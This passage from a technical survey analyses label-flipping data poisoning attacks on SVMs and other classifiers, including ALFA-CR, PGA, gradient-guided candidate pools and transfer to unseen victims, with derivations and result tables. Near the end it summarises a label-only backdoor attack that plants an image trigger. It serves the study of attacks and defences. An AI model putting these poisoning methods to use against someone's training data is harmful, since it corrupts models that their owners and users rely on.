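On ten tabular datasets with 10% of the labels flipped, Falfa reduced test accuracy by 7.6 points on average, ALFA by 7.4, and random flips by about 1. Falfa and ALFA were each best or statistically tied for best on seven of the ten. Falfa was clearly ahead on two datasets and ALFA on two others, by as much as 10.4 points to 2.3 on a dataset of yeast proteins. ALFA's flips were computed for an RBF SVM and Falfa's for a neural network, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the attack from that of the model or settle which surrogate is better.

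Chang and colleagues are more interested in how their attack can make a poisoned dataset look easy to a defender who checks only training accuracy, a side effect that ALFA should share. The surrogate's first term is the tainted classifier's training loss, so both attacks favour labels that are easy to fit. With random flips, training and test accuracy fell at a similar rate, so a defender could notice the drop in training accuracy. With the optimised flips, training accuracy on the tainted labels held up much better. On the yeast data, where the clean classifiers reached only 66% test accuracy, training accuracy even rose as the attacker flipped more labels.

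## Gradient attacks on relaxed labels

ALFA moves from one complete set of flips to another, whereas gradient attacks let each label vary continuously between +1 and -1. They compute how the SVM would respond to a small change in each label, then move the labels slightly in the most harmful direction. One calculation gives a direction for all n labels, while greedy selection needs up to n retrainings to pick a single flip.

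Xiao, Biggio and colleagues proposed ALFA-CR (for "continuous relaxation"), and Zhao and colleagues proposed projected gradient ascent (PGA). The two attacks have different objectives and compute their gradients differently, but both gradients are zero for the confidently classified points that several other attacks prefer to flip.

### What a fractional label means

In ALFA-CR, a training label z_i can take any value in an interval, and the SVM minimises its usual objective with z_i in place of y_i. A fractional label is not simply a weaker version of a whole one. If the label shrinks from y to a·y, with a between 0 and 1, the hinge loss becomes

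max(0, 1 - a m) = a × max(0, 1/a - m)

where m is the signed margin on the original label. A label of 0.5 therefore halves the example's weight but makes the SVM aim for a margin of 2 instead of 1. As a label shrinks, the example can pull harder on the boundary before it starts to fade.

In the six-point example (points at -3, -2, -1, 1, 2 and 3, linear kernel, C = 1), suppose the attacker gradually changes the label of the point at 1 from +1 to -1 and retrains along the way. The surrogate is the objective that ALFA-CR maximises, ½‖w‖² plus C times the sum of the hinge losses on the original labels.

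| Label of the point at 1 | Boundary | Test error | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.64 | -0.22 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 8% | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 8% | 0.89 |
| -0.67 | 0.5 | 8% | 0.89 |
| -1 | between 1 and 2 | 17-33% | 1.50 or more |

The boundary first moves away from the point at 1, because a smaller label requires the SVM to give that point a higher score. The surrogate rises to a peak at a label of 0.64, falls back to its starting value, rises again, and then stays flat as the label goes from 0.33 to -0.67. An attacker who only increased the surrogate would stop at 0.64 and never reach the flip.

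### Differentiating the SVM solution

To find the uphill direction, the attacker has to know how the α's and the offset b change when one label z_ℓ changes slightly. Rerunning the training for each label would give the answer, but the SVM's optimality conditions give it more cheaply:

- A reserve vector has α = 0.
- An error vector has α = C.
- A margin vector s satisfies z_s f(x_s) = 1.
- The α's satisfy Σ z_i α_i = 0.

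Assume the change is so small that no example moves from one group to another. The α's of reserve and error vectors then stay constant, and only the α's of the margin vectors and b can move. Write dα_j and db for the rates at which they change as z_ℓ increases. Differentiating the last two conditions gives one equation for each margin vector s, plus one more:

Σ_j z_s z_j K_sj dα_j + z_s db = -(z_s K_sℓ α_ℓ + [f(x_s) if s = ℓ])

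Σ_j z_j dα_j = -α_ℓ

Both sums run over the margin vectors only. Ten margin vectors give 11 equations in 11 unknowns, however large the training set is.

In the six-point example, the margin vectors are the points at 1 and -1, both with α = 0.5. The equations give derivatives with respect to the label of the point at 1: -0.75 for that point's α, -0.25 for the other α, and -0.5 for the offset b. If that label falls from 1 to 0.9, they predict α values of 0.575 and 0.525 and an offset of 0.05. Retraining gives 0.586, 0.528 and 0.056. The prediction fails once the label falls to 0.64, where the point's α reaches C and the point becomes an error vector.

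Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had already used this technique for a different attack in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). They added a mislabeled point to the training set and used gradient ascent on its features, keeping its label fixed, to increase the hinge loss on separate validation data.

Bertrand, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Differentiation for Fast Hyperparameter Selection in Non-Smooth Convex Learning*, use the same idea to tune settings such as C, and they state when it is valid. For an SVM without an offset, no example may fall between two groups, for instance with a margin of exactly 1 and α = 0, and the block of the matrix for the margin vectors must be invertible. They note that the condition about groups is hard to check in advance.

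With an offset, the requirement on the matrix is slightly looser. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues solve the system with a formula that inverts the margin vectors' block separately. In the six-point example, all four entries of that block are 1, so it has no inverse and the formula fails. The full system of three equations still has the unique solution given above. An implementation should therefore solve the full system directly, at least for linear kernels with few features.

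### The gradient at the clean labels

A change in z_ℓ moves the score of every example by

df(x_i) = K_iℓ α_ℓ + Σ_j K_ij z_j dα_j + db

and the surrogate then changes at the rate

Σ_i α_i z_i df(x_i) - C Σ_i y_i df(x_i)

The first sum comes from ½‖w‖². The second comes from the hinge losses and covers only examples whose margin on the original label is below 1.

At the clean labels, where z = y, most of this cancels. An error vector adds C y_i df(x_i) to the first sum and the same amount to the second. Reserve vectors add nothing to either. A margin vector's score has to keep satisfying z_s f(x_s) = 1, so it moves only if its own label moves, at a rate of -1. That leaves

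gradient for label ℓ = -α_ℓ y_ℓ if ℓ is a margin vector, and 0 otherwise

The first step of ALFA-CR changes only the labels of margin vectors, and changes those with the largest α most. This resembles the largest-alpha rule of Bal and colleagues but leaves out the error vectors. For a linear SVM on data with two features, there are usually at most three margin vectors, so the first step may change three labels out of 200.

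The formula treats margin vectors as having no hinge loss, as Xiao, Biggio and colleagues do. A numerical solver returns margins like 0.9999 for these points, and code that checks whether the margin is below 1 would count them as having a loss. The gradient for such a point would then be (C - α_ℓ) y_ℓ, which pushes the label away from a flip. Identifying margin vectors by their α values avoids this error.

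### How ALFA-CR turns soft labels into flips

The attacker chooses a total number of steps N, at least as large as the budget L, and a step size t. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Train the clean SVM and set every z_i to y_i.
2. Compute the gradient and move all the labels by t times it. Move any label that leaves the allowed interval back to the nearest end.
3. Retrain the SVM on the fractional labels. If the surrogate is at least as high as the best so far, save these labels as the best soft labels.
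4. After every N/L steps (rounded down), raise the number of hard flips p by one. Rank the examples by how far their best soft label has moved from the original, flip the top p, and reset all the other labels to their clean values.
5. Stop when p reaches L.

With N = 500 and L = 100, the attacker adds a flip after every five steps. Each new set of p flips need not include the earlier ones, because the attacker ranks all the examples again each time. Greedy selection can't revise its choices in this way.

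The regular conversion also gets the attack past peaks like the one at 0.64. In the six-point example, the gradient shrinks the labels at 1 and -1 together until they stall at about 0.71 and -0.71, where the surrogate is 1.0, the boundary is still at 0 and there are no test errors. With a budget of one, the conversion then flips one of the two labels, which raises the test error to between 17% and 33%. No other single flip does more damage.

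After converting soft labels to hard ones, the printed algorithm computes the next gradient from the SVM trained on the soft labels, so its α's don't correspond to the new hard labels. Retraining the SVM once after each conversion fixes this small gap.

On a linearly separable synthetic dataset with 20 of 200 labels flipped, ALFA-CR raised a linear SVM's test error from 2.25% to 8%. ALFA and furthest-first both reached 4.9%. This is only one small dataset, but it shows that the attack can still work when it starts from the margin vectors.

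### PGA: pulling the SVM towards a target

PGA doesn't measure loss at all. The attacker first picks a target weight vector w* and then looks for flips that turn the tainted weight vector w towards it, by maximising the cosine of the angle between them:

U = w·w* / (‖w‖ ‖w*‖)

Here w includes the offset, because Zhao and colleagues add a constant feature of 1 to every example. For an integrity attack, the attacker labels the chosen inputs as desired and trains w* on them. For an availability attack, the attacker trains w* on the original data with every label reversed.

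The switches z_i, which are 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, can now take any value from 0 to 1. Since y'_i = y_i(1 - 2z_i), the chain rule splits the gradient into three factors:

dU/dz_i = (dU/dw) · (dw/dy'_i) × (dy'_i/dz_i)

- The factor dU/dw is (‖w‖² w* - (w·w*) w) / (‖w‖³ ‖w*‖).
- The factor dy'_i/dz_i is -2y_i.
- The factor dw/dy'_i depends on how the SVM retrains. Zhao and colleagues approximate it using w = Σ α_j y'_j x_j, which gives α_i x_i.

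The exact derivative of w has a second term:

dw/dy'_i = α_i x_i + Σ_j y'_j x_j (dα_j/dy'_i)

The approximation drops the sum, which is the response of all the α's to the changed label. ALFA-CR solves its linear system to compute this response.

The dropped term can be large enough to reverse the sign of the derivative. In the six-point example with a constant feature, the clean SVM has an offset of 0 and a weight of 1. For the label at 1, the approximation gives a derivative of 0.5 for both the offset and the weight, while the exact value is -0.5 for both, so the approximation predicts that a very small change in the label will move both parameters in the wrong direction.

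For a complete flip, though, the approximation gives the right direction. Reversing the label at 1 and retraining lowers both the offset and the weight by a third. The approximation predicts that both will fall, although by 1, while the exact derivative predicts that both will rise. The approximation holds every α fixed during the flip, which avoids the misleading first part of the path through fractional labels. It becomes exact if C is small enough that every α stays at C whatever the labels are. One tiny dataset can't show how often the approximation gives the better direction, but it does show that dropping the term doesn't always hurt the attacker.

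### Which points PGA prefers to flip

For the availability attack, the formula has a simple reading. Reversing every label reverses the SVM, so w* = -w_clean. Let m_i and m'_i be the margins of example i under the clean and the tainted SVM, both on the original label, and let c be the cosine of the angle between w_clean and w. Then

dU/dz_i = (2α_i / ‖w‖) × (m_i / ‖w_clean‖ - c m'_i / ‖w‖)

PGA therefore raises the switches of points whose margins have fallen, much as ALFA does, but it weights them by α_i.

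In the four-corner example used earlier for tilting, the label is the sign of the first coordinate. If C is small enough to fix every α, then after five flips at (1, 1) and five at (-1, -1), the bracket in the formula is 0.29 for the remaining points at those two corners and -0.18 for the points at the other two. PGA would therefore keep flipping points at the same corners, which would rotate the boundary further.

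At the clean labels, m'_i equals m_i and c is 1, so the gradient is zero for every point. The clean SVM points in exactly the opposite direction to the target, and U is at its minimum there. An attacker who started with no flips would never change the labels, so PGA starts from random switches.

At the other extreme, U reaches 1 when the SVM's predictions are completely reversed, so that it misclassifies everything it used to classify correctly. As with furthest-first, a defender who noticed could simply reverse the predictions.

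### The PGA algorithm

1. Draw a random switch between 0 and 1 for every example, flip the L labels with the largest switches, and train the SVM.
2. Compute the gradient from this SVM and add a step size times the gradient to the switches.
3. Project the switches back onto the budget. First cut each one to between 0 and 1. If they still add up to more than L, reduce them until they add up to L.
4. Flip the L labels with the largest switches and retrain.
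5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack converges or reaches its iteration limit.

The usual way to do the reduction in step 3 is to subtract the same amount from every switch and replace any negative results with 0. With L = 1 and switches of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, the amount is about 0.37, which leaves 0.53, 0.33, 0.13 and 0.

PGA trains the SVM only on whole labels, evaluates the gradient there, and uses it to adjust the switches. The attacker can therefore use ordinary SVM software, whereas ALFA-CR trains on fractional labels, which require a general quadratic solver or a modified package.

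The printed pseudocode for step 4 seems to have the same error as the 2012 ALFA pseudocode, a loop that would flip every label. The intention is almost certainly to flip only the L largest.

### RBF kernels

The target w* and the products w·w* need actual weight vectors, and an RBF SVM has infinitely many weights. Zhao and colleagues replace the kernel with random Fourier features. The attacker draws q random vectors ω_1, ..., ω_q and describes each example by 2q new features, the sine and cosine of every ω_k·x. The product of two such descriptions is

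Σ_k cos(ω_k·(x - x'))

For the kernel exp(-γ‖x - x'‖²), the components of each ω_k are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2γ. The average of the cosines then approaches the kernel value as q grows. PGA can attack a linear SVM trained on the new features as before.

The printed feature formula omits a factor of 1/√q, so the product approximates q times the kernel. This has the same effect as multiplying C by q, which means an attacker who copied the formula would be attacking a differently tuned SVM.

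The approximation is least accurate for distant points. Their similarity should be near 0, but with q = 200 it is typically off by about 0.05. These errors can add up to a noticeable error in the score of an example that has thousands of distant points, though a larger q reduces it. ALFA-CR doesn't need this approximation because its formulas use only kernel values.

### Why reserve vectors get no gradient

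In both attacks the gradient for a reserve vector is exactly zero, because its α is 0. The PGA gradient formula has α_i as a factor. In ALFA-CR, the right-hand sides of the equations are all proportional to α_ℓ, apart from the f(x_s) term, which appears only if ℓ is a margin vector. They are therefore all 0 for a reserve vector, so neither the α values nor b change. The one remaining term in df(x_i), K_iℓ α_ℓ, is also 0. This holds for any labels, not just the clean ones.

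The zero gradient is correct, since a reserve vector with m = 3 has no effect on the SVM until its label falls below 1/3 and its margin requirement of 1/a exceeds 3. But the attacker will eventually change the label to -1, and the gradient doesn't measure the effect of that full change.

Tilting and furthest-first favor these points. The gradient and the largest-alpha rule miss them because both methods depend on the α that a point has with its current label.

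Biggio and colleagues met the same problem in their 2012 attack, where the gradient is proportional to the added point's α. They warn that if the point becomes a reserve vector, this "halts further progress". To avoid this, they begin with a copy of a point from the other class and flip its label, choosing one deep enough inside that class for the copy to be an error vector from the start.

Random starts do something similar for PGA. If the L initial flips include a confidently classified point, that point usually becomes an error vector, which gives PGA a gradient for deciding whether to keep the flip. Zhao and colleagues report the best of 50 runs. With 10% of the labels flipped, a given point has only a 0.5% chance of being left out of all 50 starting sets. But a particular group of five points starts flipped together only about once in 100,000 runs, so restarts are much less likely to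 test a particular combination than a single point.

A reserve vector can also be flipped later, if the switch of a flipped point drops below the reserve vector's. But which reserve vector is flipped depends on the random starting values, not on how much damage the flip would do.

In a two-feature example with 100 training points, Zhao and colleagues observed that PGA mostly flipped extreme points. This fits the formula, in which distant points have large margins and therefore large gradients once their α is above 0. Zhao and colleagues don't show how much the random starts contributed.

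ALFA-CR has no random start and depends on its hard flips to bring new points into the gradient. In the six-point example, flipping the label at 1 raises the α of the reserve vector at 2 from 0 to 1, so later gradients can include it. If fewer than p labels have moved when a conversion is due, the remaining examples are all tied at zero, and the sorting routine picks among them arbitrarily.

### What each step costs

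All three relaxation attacks train one SVM per step, so the number of steps matters more than the rest of the work.

| Attack | Other work per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| ALFA | sort n values | 5 to 10 |
| ALFA-CR | solve a system with one equation per margin vector, plus one | about N, at least L |
| PGA | n dot products and a sort | up to the chosen limit, in each of 50 runs |

ALFA-CR needs to solve its system only once per step, not once per label, because the attacker wants the gradient of a single number, the surrogate. The attacker can solve the system for the surrogate's sensitivity to each equation, then combine the result with each label's right-hand side.

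Zhao and colleagues say that PGA scales much better than ALFA because ALFA solves two optimisation problems in each round, while PGA trains one linear classifier. This is true of ALFA as Xiao, Xiao and Eckert describe it, but with equal flip costs, a round of ALFA needs only a sort and ordinary SVM training, which takes about as much computation as a step of PGA. If each PGA run took only ten steps, 50 runs would train a classifier about 500 times, compared with ten times for ALFA.

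### Using gradients to narrow the search

Vasu, Seetharaman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers*, instead use gradients to choose a pool of candidate examples. They train a gradient-boosted tree model (an ensemble of decision trees, each correcting the ones before) and compute the gradient of its loss with respect to each example's prediction. A small gradient means that the model fits the example well. The pool consists mostly of these well-fitted examples, plus a small random sample of the others. In one setting, it contained the 49% of the data with the smallest gradients and 1% from the rest.

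The attack then runs ALFA's alternation on this pool, usually with logistic regression as the classifier. One version solves the linear program, and another, called sGDS, replaces it with sorting. Neither uses gradient ascent. The attack favours examples that a model fits confidently, so it starts from the kind of point that the SVM gradients leave out.

Against logistic regression, sGDS caused more errors than PGA in 16 of 18 combinations of dataset and budget and tied in one. On a dataset of banknote measurements with 30% of the labels flipped, the error was 53.5% under sGDS and 32% under PGA. Part of the difference may arise because sGDS keeps the iteration that did the most damage on validation data, while PGA as published returns its last iteration. The results also provide little evidence on whether well-fitted points are best for attacking an SVM, because the two attacks differ in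 both candidate pool and objective.

Vasu and colleagues report that an iteration took 193 seconds for PGA and 21 for sGDS. They attribute the gap partly to matrix multiplication in PGA's gradient, but the gradient needs only one dot product per example. On their largest dataset, with 12,000 examples and 2,351 features, that is about 28 million multiplications, which take well under a second. The gap more likely comes from the solver, since they trained logistic regression in its dual form for PGA and in its primal form for sGDS.

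El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, avoid the zero gradient by scoring complete flips instead of small label changes. In logistic regression, each example contributes (p - t)x to the gradient, where p is the predicted probability of class +1 and t is 1 or 0 according to the label. Flipping the label changes this contribution by x or -x, whatever the value of p. Their attacker flips the labels whose changes most strongly oppose the honest gradient, and they prove this is the best choice for a single step when the learner averages its gradients.

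This attacker has more power than the ones above because it can access the model throughout training and choose new flips in every round, but the scoring idea doesn't depend on that. Under the hinge loss, an example with a margin m above 1 (a reserve vector) has zero gradient, so flipping its label changes the gradient by x, up to sign. Flipping an example inside the band (m between -1 and 1) reverses a gradient of x, a change of 2x. Scored by this change, a reserve vector would count half as much as a point inside the band with the same features, instead of nothing.

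## Attacks on a model the attacker cannot see

In the attacks described so far, the attacker could train an SVM with the victim's kernel and C and test the flips on it. Zhao and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their attacker chooses a model, called the substitute, computes the flips that would reduce its accuracy most, and submits those labels to the unknown victim. The attack transfers if the victim also loses accuracy.

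Zhao and colleagues computed the flips with PGA, but ALFA or greedy selection could be used in the same way. They used the real data with a substitute model. The idea of a stand-in trained on similar data is older, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* credits it to Nelson, Biggio and their colleagues.

### What stays hidden

The attacker doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm, its settings (including C and the kernel) or its trained parameters. The attacker also computes the flips offline, so it never sees a prediction.

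The attacker cannot see the victim's model but knows the features and original label of every training example, and can change up to L of the labels. The attacker trains a substitute model on these features, so they must be in the form the victim uses. Vasu and colleagues, who use the same threat model, have in mind a malicious data provider. A crowd worker who labels a few hundred examples and never sees the rest knows much less.

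The experiments withhold less information from the attacker than the threat model allows. Zhao and colleagues test substitutes that are a different type of model from the victim, but they report no case in which the attacker correctly guesses that the victim is an RBF SVM and gets C or the kernel width wrong.

### Five substitutes and eight victims

Zhao and colleagues attacked five substitutes: a linear SVM, logistic regression, a least-squares SVM, and SVMs with polynomial and RBF kernels. The least-squares SVM penalises a point with margin m by (1 - m)², so points with margins above 1 also add to the loss. They then trained eight victims on each set of tainted labels: the same five models, naive Bayes, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the most common label among the closest training examples.

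The attacker flipped 30% of the labels and kept the best of 50 PGA runs. The datasets were Australian (690 credit applications), Spambase (4,601 emails) and Skin (5,000 pixels with three colour values each). The table gives each victim's accuracy averaged over the three datasets, with substitutes in rows and victims in columns. Lower accuracy means more damage.

| Substitute | Linear SVM | Logistic | Least-squares SVM | Polynomial SVM | RBF SVM | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
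|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Logistic | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Least-squares SVM | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Polynomial SVM | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| RBF SVM | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

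Flips made for a linear model carry over to other linear models and, a little less strongly, to nonlinear ones. Flips made for an RBF SVM mostly hurt RBF SVMs. The contrast is sharpest on Skin, where the RBF flips cut the RBF victim's accuracy to 0.38 but left the linear SVM at 0.94. The logistic victim had an accuracy of 0.90 under the same flips. The tables don't include clean accuracies, but Vasu and colleagues measured an error of 8.3% for logistic regression on clean Skin data, so the flips did almost no damage to it.

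An attacker who doesn't know the victim's kernel loses little by assuming it is linear. An RBF victim averages 0.54 under flips chosen for a linear SVM, compared with 0.49 under flips chosen for an RBF SVM. Wrongly assuming an RBF kernel hurts the attack much more, leaving a linear victim at 0.86 instead of 0.47.

Individual results are noisier than the averages. On Skin, flips chosen to attack the polynomial SVM left the linear SVM at 0.90 and logistic regression at 0.60, although those two models usually learn similar boundaries. The flips may have given the two classes almost equal influence on the boundary, so that a small difference in the loss function decided which way it went.

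### Why transfer runs mostly one way

Zhao and colleagues don't explain the asymmetry, but the four-corner example (25 training points at each corner of a square, positive on the right and negative on the left) suggests a reason. With γ = 1, points at different corners have almost no similarity under the RBF kernel, so an RBF SVM with C = 1 gives each corner the label that most of its points have. With 30 flips, the attacker can reverse the majority at two corners, using 15 flips at each.

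| Where the flips go | RBF SVM accuracy | Linear SVM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| top right and top left | 50% | 100% |
| top right and bottom left | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, the flips cancel out for the linear SVM, as they did earlier with five flips at each of these corners. In the second row, most labels are negative at each top corner and positive at each bottom corner. A horizontal line separates these majority labels, so the linear boundary rotates by 90 degrees. The RBF SVM also fits the majority labels.

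Label flips that mislead a linear model tend to form a pattern that a straight boundary can fit, and a flexible model can usually fit it too. Flips that mislead an RBF SVM may form a pattern that no straight boundary fits, and they then act as noise for a linear SVM. With four corners, four of the six possible pairs of corners would hurt both SVMs if flipped, but with many clusters a straight boundary would fit a much smaller share of the patterns.

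PGA also seems to be worse at attacking nonlinear SVMs. On Spambase, the polynomial SVM scored 0.76 under the flips PGA chose for it, but fell to 0.62 under those chosen for the linear SVM. On Australian, an RBF SVM scored 0.55 under its own flips and 0.49 under the linear SVM's. A better attack on the RBF SVM would have found flips at least as harmful as the linear SVM's. Linear substitutes may therefore look better partly because PGA uses a rougher approximation for RBF kernels.

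### Accuracy on the training points

The transfer tables probably show accuracy on the training points, scored against their original labels, rather than accuracy on fresh data. Zhao and colleagues define the test set for an availability attack as the training points with their labels reversed, and they describe the accuracy they plot for different budgets as training-set accuracy.

This matters most for the nearest-neighbour column. In the three original tables, 14 of its 15 entries lie between 0.69 and 0.71, whichever substitute was used. A model that memorised its training labels, 30% of them wrong, would score exactly 0.70. Zhao and colleagues don't state the number of neighbours, but they used MATLAB's default settings, which set it to one. Each training point is then its own nearest neighbour, so the classifier returns the label it was given.

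If that is what happened, the column reflects the flip budget and would look the same for random flips, so its entries are not evidence for or against transfer. This is an inference from the numbers and the software defaults, but it would explain why the column barely moves. Fresh test data might not help much, because a one-neighbour classifier errs wherever the closest training point has a flipped label. That would happen for about 30% of test points unless the flipped points are nearest to unusually many or few of them.

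Decision trees can also memorise much of their training data, and the values in their column stay between 0.62 and 0.76. The linear columns are more trustworthy because a linear model with at most 57 features can't memorise thousands of labels.

For models that don't memorise, 0.70 is a useful dividing line. The RBF victim scored 0.38 on Skin, so it misclassified at least 32% of the points despite their correct labels. The linear SVM scored 0.94, so it gave at least four in five of the flipped points their original class if the attacker used the whole budget.

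Naive Bayes doesn't memorise its training data, yet it did worse than any other victim under flips made for linear models. The tables have no row for random flips, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from transfer and how much from the victim's own sensitivity to flipped labels, which varies a lot between models. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 5% of the labels of a handwritten-digit dataset lowered the accuracy of a linear SVM by 2.75 points and that of a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) by 0.55 points.

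### Later tests of transfer

Vasu and colleagues repeated the design with five models, each used as both substitute and victim, and flipped 30% of the labels in each of five datasets. Their nearest-neighbour victim's error ranged from 22% to 46%, so the choice of flips did affect it. But for LightGBM, a gradient-boosted tree model, 24 of the 25 errors lay between 28% and 33%. That again looks like memorisation, and Vasu and colleagues don't say which points they measured error on.

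Their test on EMBER, a malware dataset, did use separate validation data. The attacker flipped 10% of 12,000 labels. OGDS is the linear-program version of their attack.

| Source of the flips | LightGBM error | Nearest-neighbour error |
|---|---|---|
| no flips | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| PGA on logistic regression | 7.8% | 19.0% |
| OGDS on logistic regression | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| OGDS on nearest neighbours | 4.6% | 24.5% |
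| OGDS on LightGBM | 5.3% | 18.7% |
| OGDS on naive Bayes | 4.4% | 19.8% |

The most harmful substitute was logistic regression, which had an error of 41% on this data before any flips, so an attacker evidently doesn't need an accurate substitute. Logistic regression with PGA did far less damage, so the method of choosing flips matters as well as the substitute. Flips aimed at LightGBM raised its error by only 3 percentage points, so an attack on a known model can fall far short of the worst case. However, these results come from one dataset, and the victim was not an SVM.

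Bal and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can't see the victim's parameters could fit a kernel SVM to the available data and flip labels by the largest-alpha rule. They don't test this, but list transfer attacks based on SVMs as future work.

Their experiments do include another kind of transfer attack. On Moon, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, they ran furthest-first on a linear classifier and then trained other models on the altered labels. With 25% of the labels flipped, accuracy on clean test data fell from 0.968 to 0.717 for an RBF SVM and from 0.960 to 0.647 for a small neural network. This is better evidence than the 2017 tables that flips chosen with a linear model hurt nonlinear models, because the test points were new and had clean labels. The experiment has no random-flip baseline either, but the RBF SVM's 28% error is larger than the 25% of labels flipped.

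In the other direction, they used the language model RoBERTa to choose which film-review labels to flip. With 40% of the labels flipped, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 0.911 to 0.772, while the accuracy of an RBF SVM trained on features extracted from RoBERTa fell only to 0.858. If those features came from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on clean labels, the SVM benefited from those labels, so the gap may overstate how poorly the flips transferred.

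Linear substitutes look weaker in studies of poisoning that alters the examples themselves. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports that the best substitutes match the victim's complexity, although simple logistic and ridge classifiers transferred better to linear victims. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), points crafted against logistic regression or a simple neural network had much less impact on other models, while points crafted against a convolutional network (a type designed for images) worked on all of them. These results may not apply to label flips, because an attacker who can move points has many more ways to exploit the quirks of one model than an attacker who can only reverse labels.

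### Seeing only part of the data

Someone who supplies labels usually sees the examples they label, but may not see anyone else's. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi separate the share k of the data that the attacker controls from the share b of those labels that the attacker may flip, so the attacker flips a share kb of all labels. They found that, for the same kb, a larger k can do more damage than a larger b. For example, flipping 10% of the labels in half of the data can be worse than flipping half of the labels in 10% of it, presumably because the attacker has more examples to choose from. They suggest, only as a concept, that an attacker who can't read the model during training could train a substitute on the controlled examples.

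An attacker who does this with an SVM has to correct for the missing data. Suppose the attacker sees 200 of 1,000 training examples, flips the labels of 60, and trains a substitute on those 200. Then 30% of the substitute's training labels are wrong, but only 6% of the victim's, so flips that badly damage the substitute could have almost no effect on the victim. One remedy is to add four clean copies of the sample to the substitute's training set, as a stand-in for the 800 unseen examples.

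Rules that score each point once need less correction. Furthest-first needs only a rough estimate of the clean boundary, which a few hundred examples can often provide. No published experiment seems to test an SVM against an attacker with only a partial sample.

The closest test, *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), has the different goal of planting a backdoor, which it does by changing labels alone. A backdoor makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and behave normally otherwise. The attacker trains a backdoored model on altered images, then adjusts soft labels for the clean images until a training step on them moves a model in nearly the same direction as a step on the altered images. Finally, the attacker changes the labels whose soft versions most strongly favour a wrong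 class. Changing 1,000 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 made the trigger work 99.4% of the time and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

Jha and colleagues report that the attack still works when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture and has only part of the training data. Their setting differs from that of an SVM trained on a few hundred points, because the victim is a neural network trained on 50,000 images and the attacker wants to keep ordinary accuracy high. Still, the result shows that carefully chosen labels can carry over to an unseen model. The attack remains a concern, and *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) studies how a defender could find such labels. Simple filters can miss some of them. Of 1,500 labels changed to make a model classify trucks as deer, only 1,297 were on truck images and only 1,209 were changed to "deer".

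## How much error each flipped label causes

A simple way to compare the attacks is to subtract the clean SVM's test error from the tainted SVM's and divide by the number of flips. An attack that raises the error from 2% to 22% with 20 flips adds one percentage point per flip.

The error each flipped label causes depends on the size of the training set, because one flip changes 1% of 100 labels but only 0.01% of 10,000. Dividing the added error by the percentage of labels flipped, rather than the number, makes studies of different sizes easier to compare.

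### The published results on one scale

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) and Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) tested their attacks on points with two features, where either a straight line or a parabola separates the classes. Both studies used C = 1, flipped 20 labels and measured the error on 800 fresh points. The 2012 study trained on 100 examples, so it flipped 20% of the labels, while the 2015 study trained on 200 and flipped 10%. The last row of the table is the main result for PGA, from Zhao and colleagues, who flipped 30% of the labels in W8a, a dataset of 10,000 examples.

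| Test | Attack | Error after flips | Points added per flip | Points added per 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, straight data, linear SVM (clean error 1.8%) | ALFA | 21.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | furthest-first | 9.5% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| | random | 1.9% | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 2012, curved data, RBF SVM (clean error 5.1%) | ALFA | 40.8% | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| | furthest-first | 12.9% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
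| | random | 9.4% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2015, straight data, linear SVM (clean error 2.25%) | correlated clusters | 10% | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| | random, best of ten | 5.5% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| | ALFA | 4.875% | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 2015, curved data, RBF SVM (clean error 2.5%) | correlated clusters | 21.75% | 0.96 | 1.93 |
| | ALFA | 14.625% | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| | random, best of ten | 5.875% | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 2017, W8a, linear SVM (clean error about 10%) | PGA, best of 50 | about 70% | 0.02 | 2.00 |

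The PGA row shows why the second measure is needed. Each PGA flip added very little error because there were 3,000 of them, but PGA added the most error in the table per 1% of labels flipped. Zhao and colleagues measured this error on the training points, but a linear SVM with 300 features can't memorise much of a set of 10,000, so the error on new points was probably similar.

In 2012 experiments, random flips raised the linear SVM's errors on 800 test points from about 14 to 15, while ALFA raised them to 174. The hinge loss helps explain why random flips did so little. When a flipped point lies very close to an unflipped neighbour, the SVM has two contradictory labels for nearly the same input. Their combined loss is 2 for any score between -1 and 1, and rises outside that range. The pair therefore pulls large scores back towards that range but favours neither class. *Is nasty noise actually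 harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that ignore such pairs completely. An SVM comes close to doing so when its scores are small.

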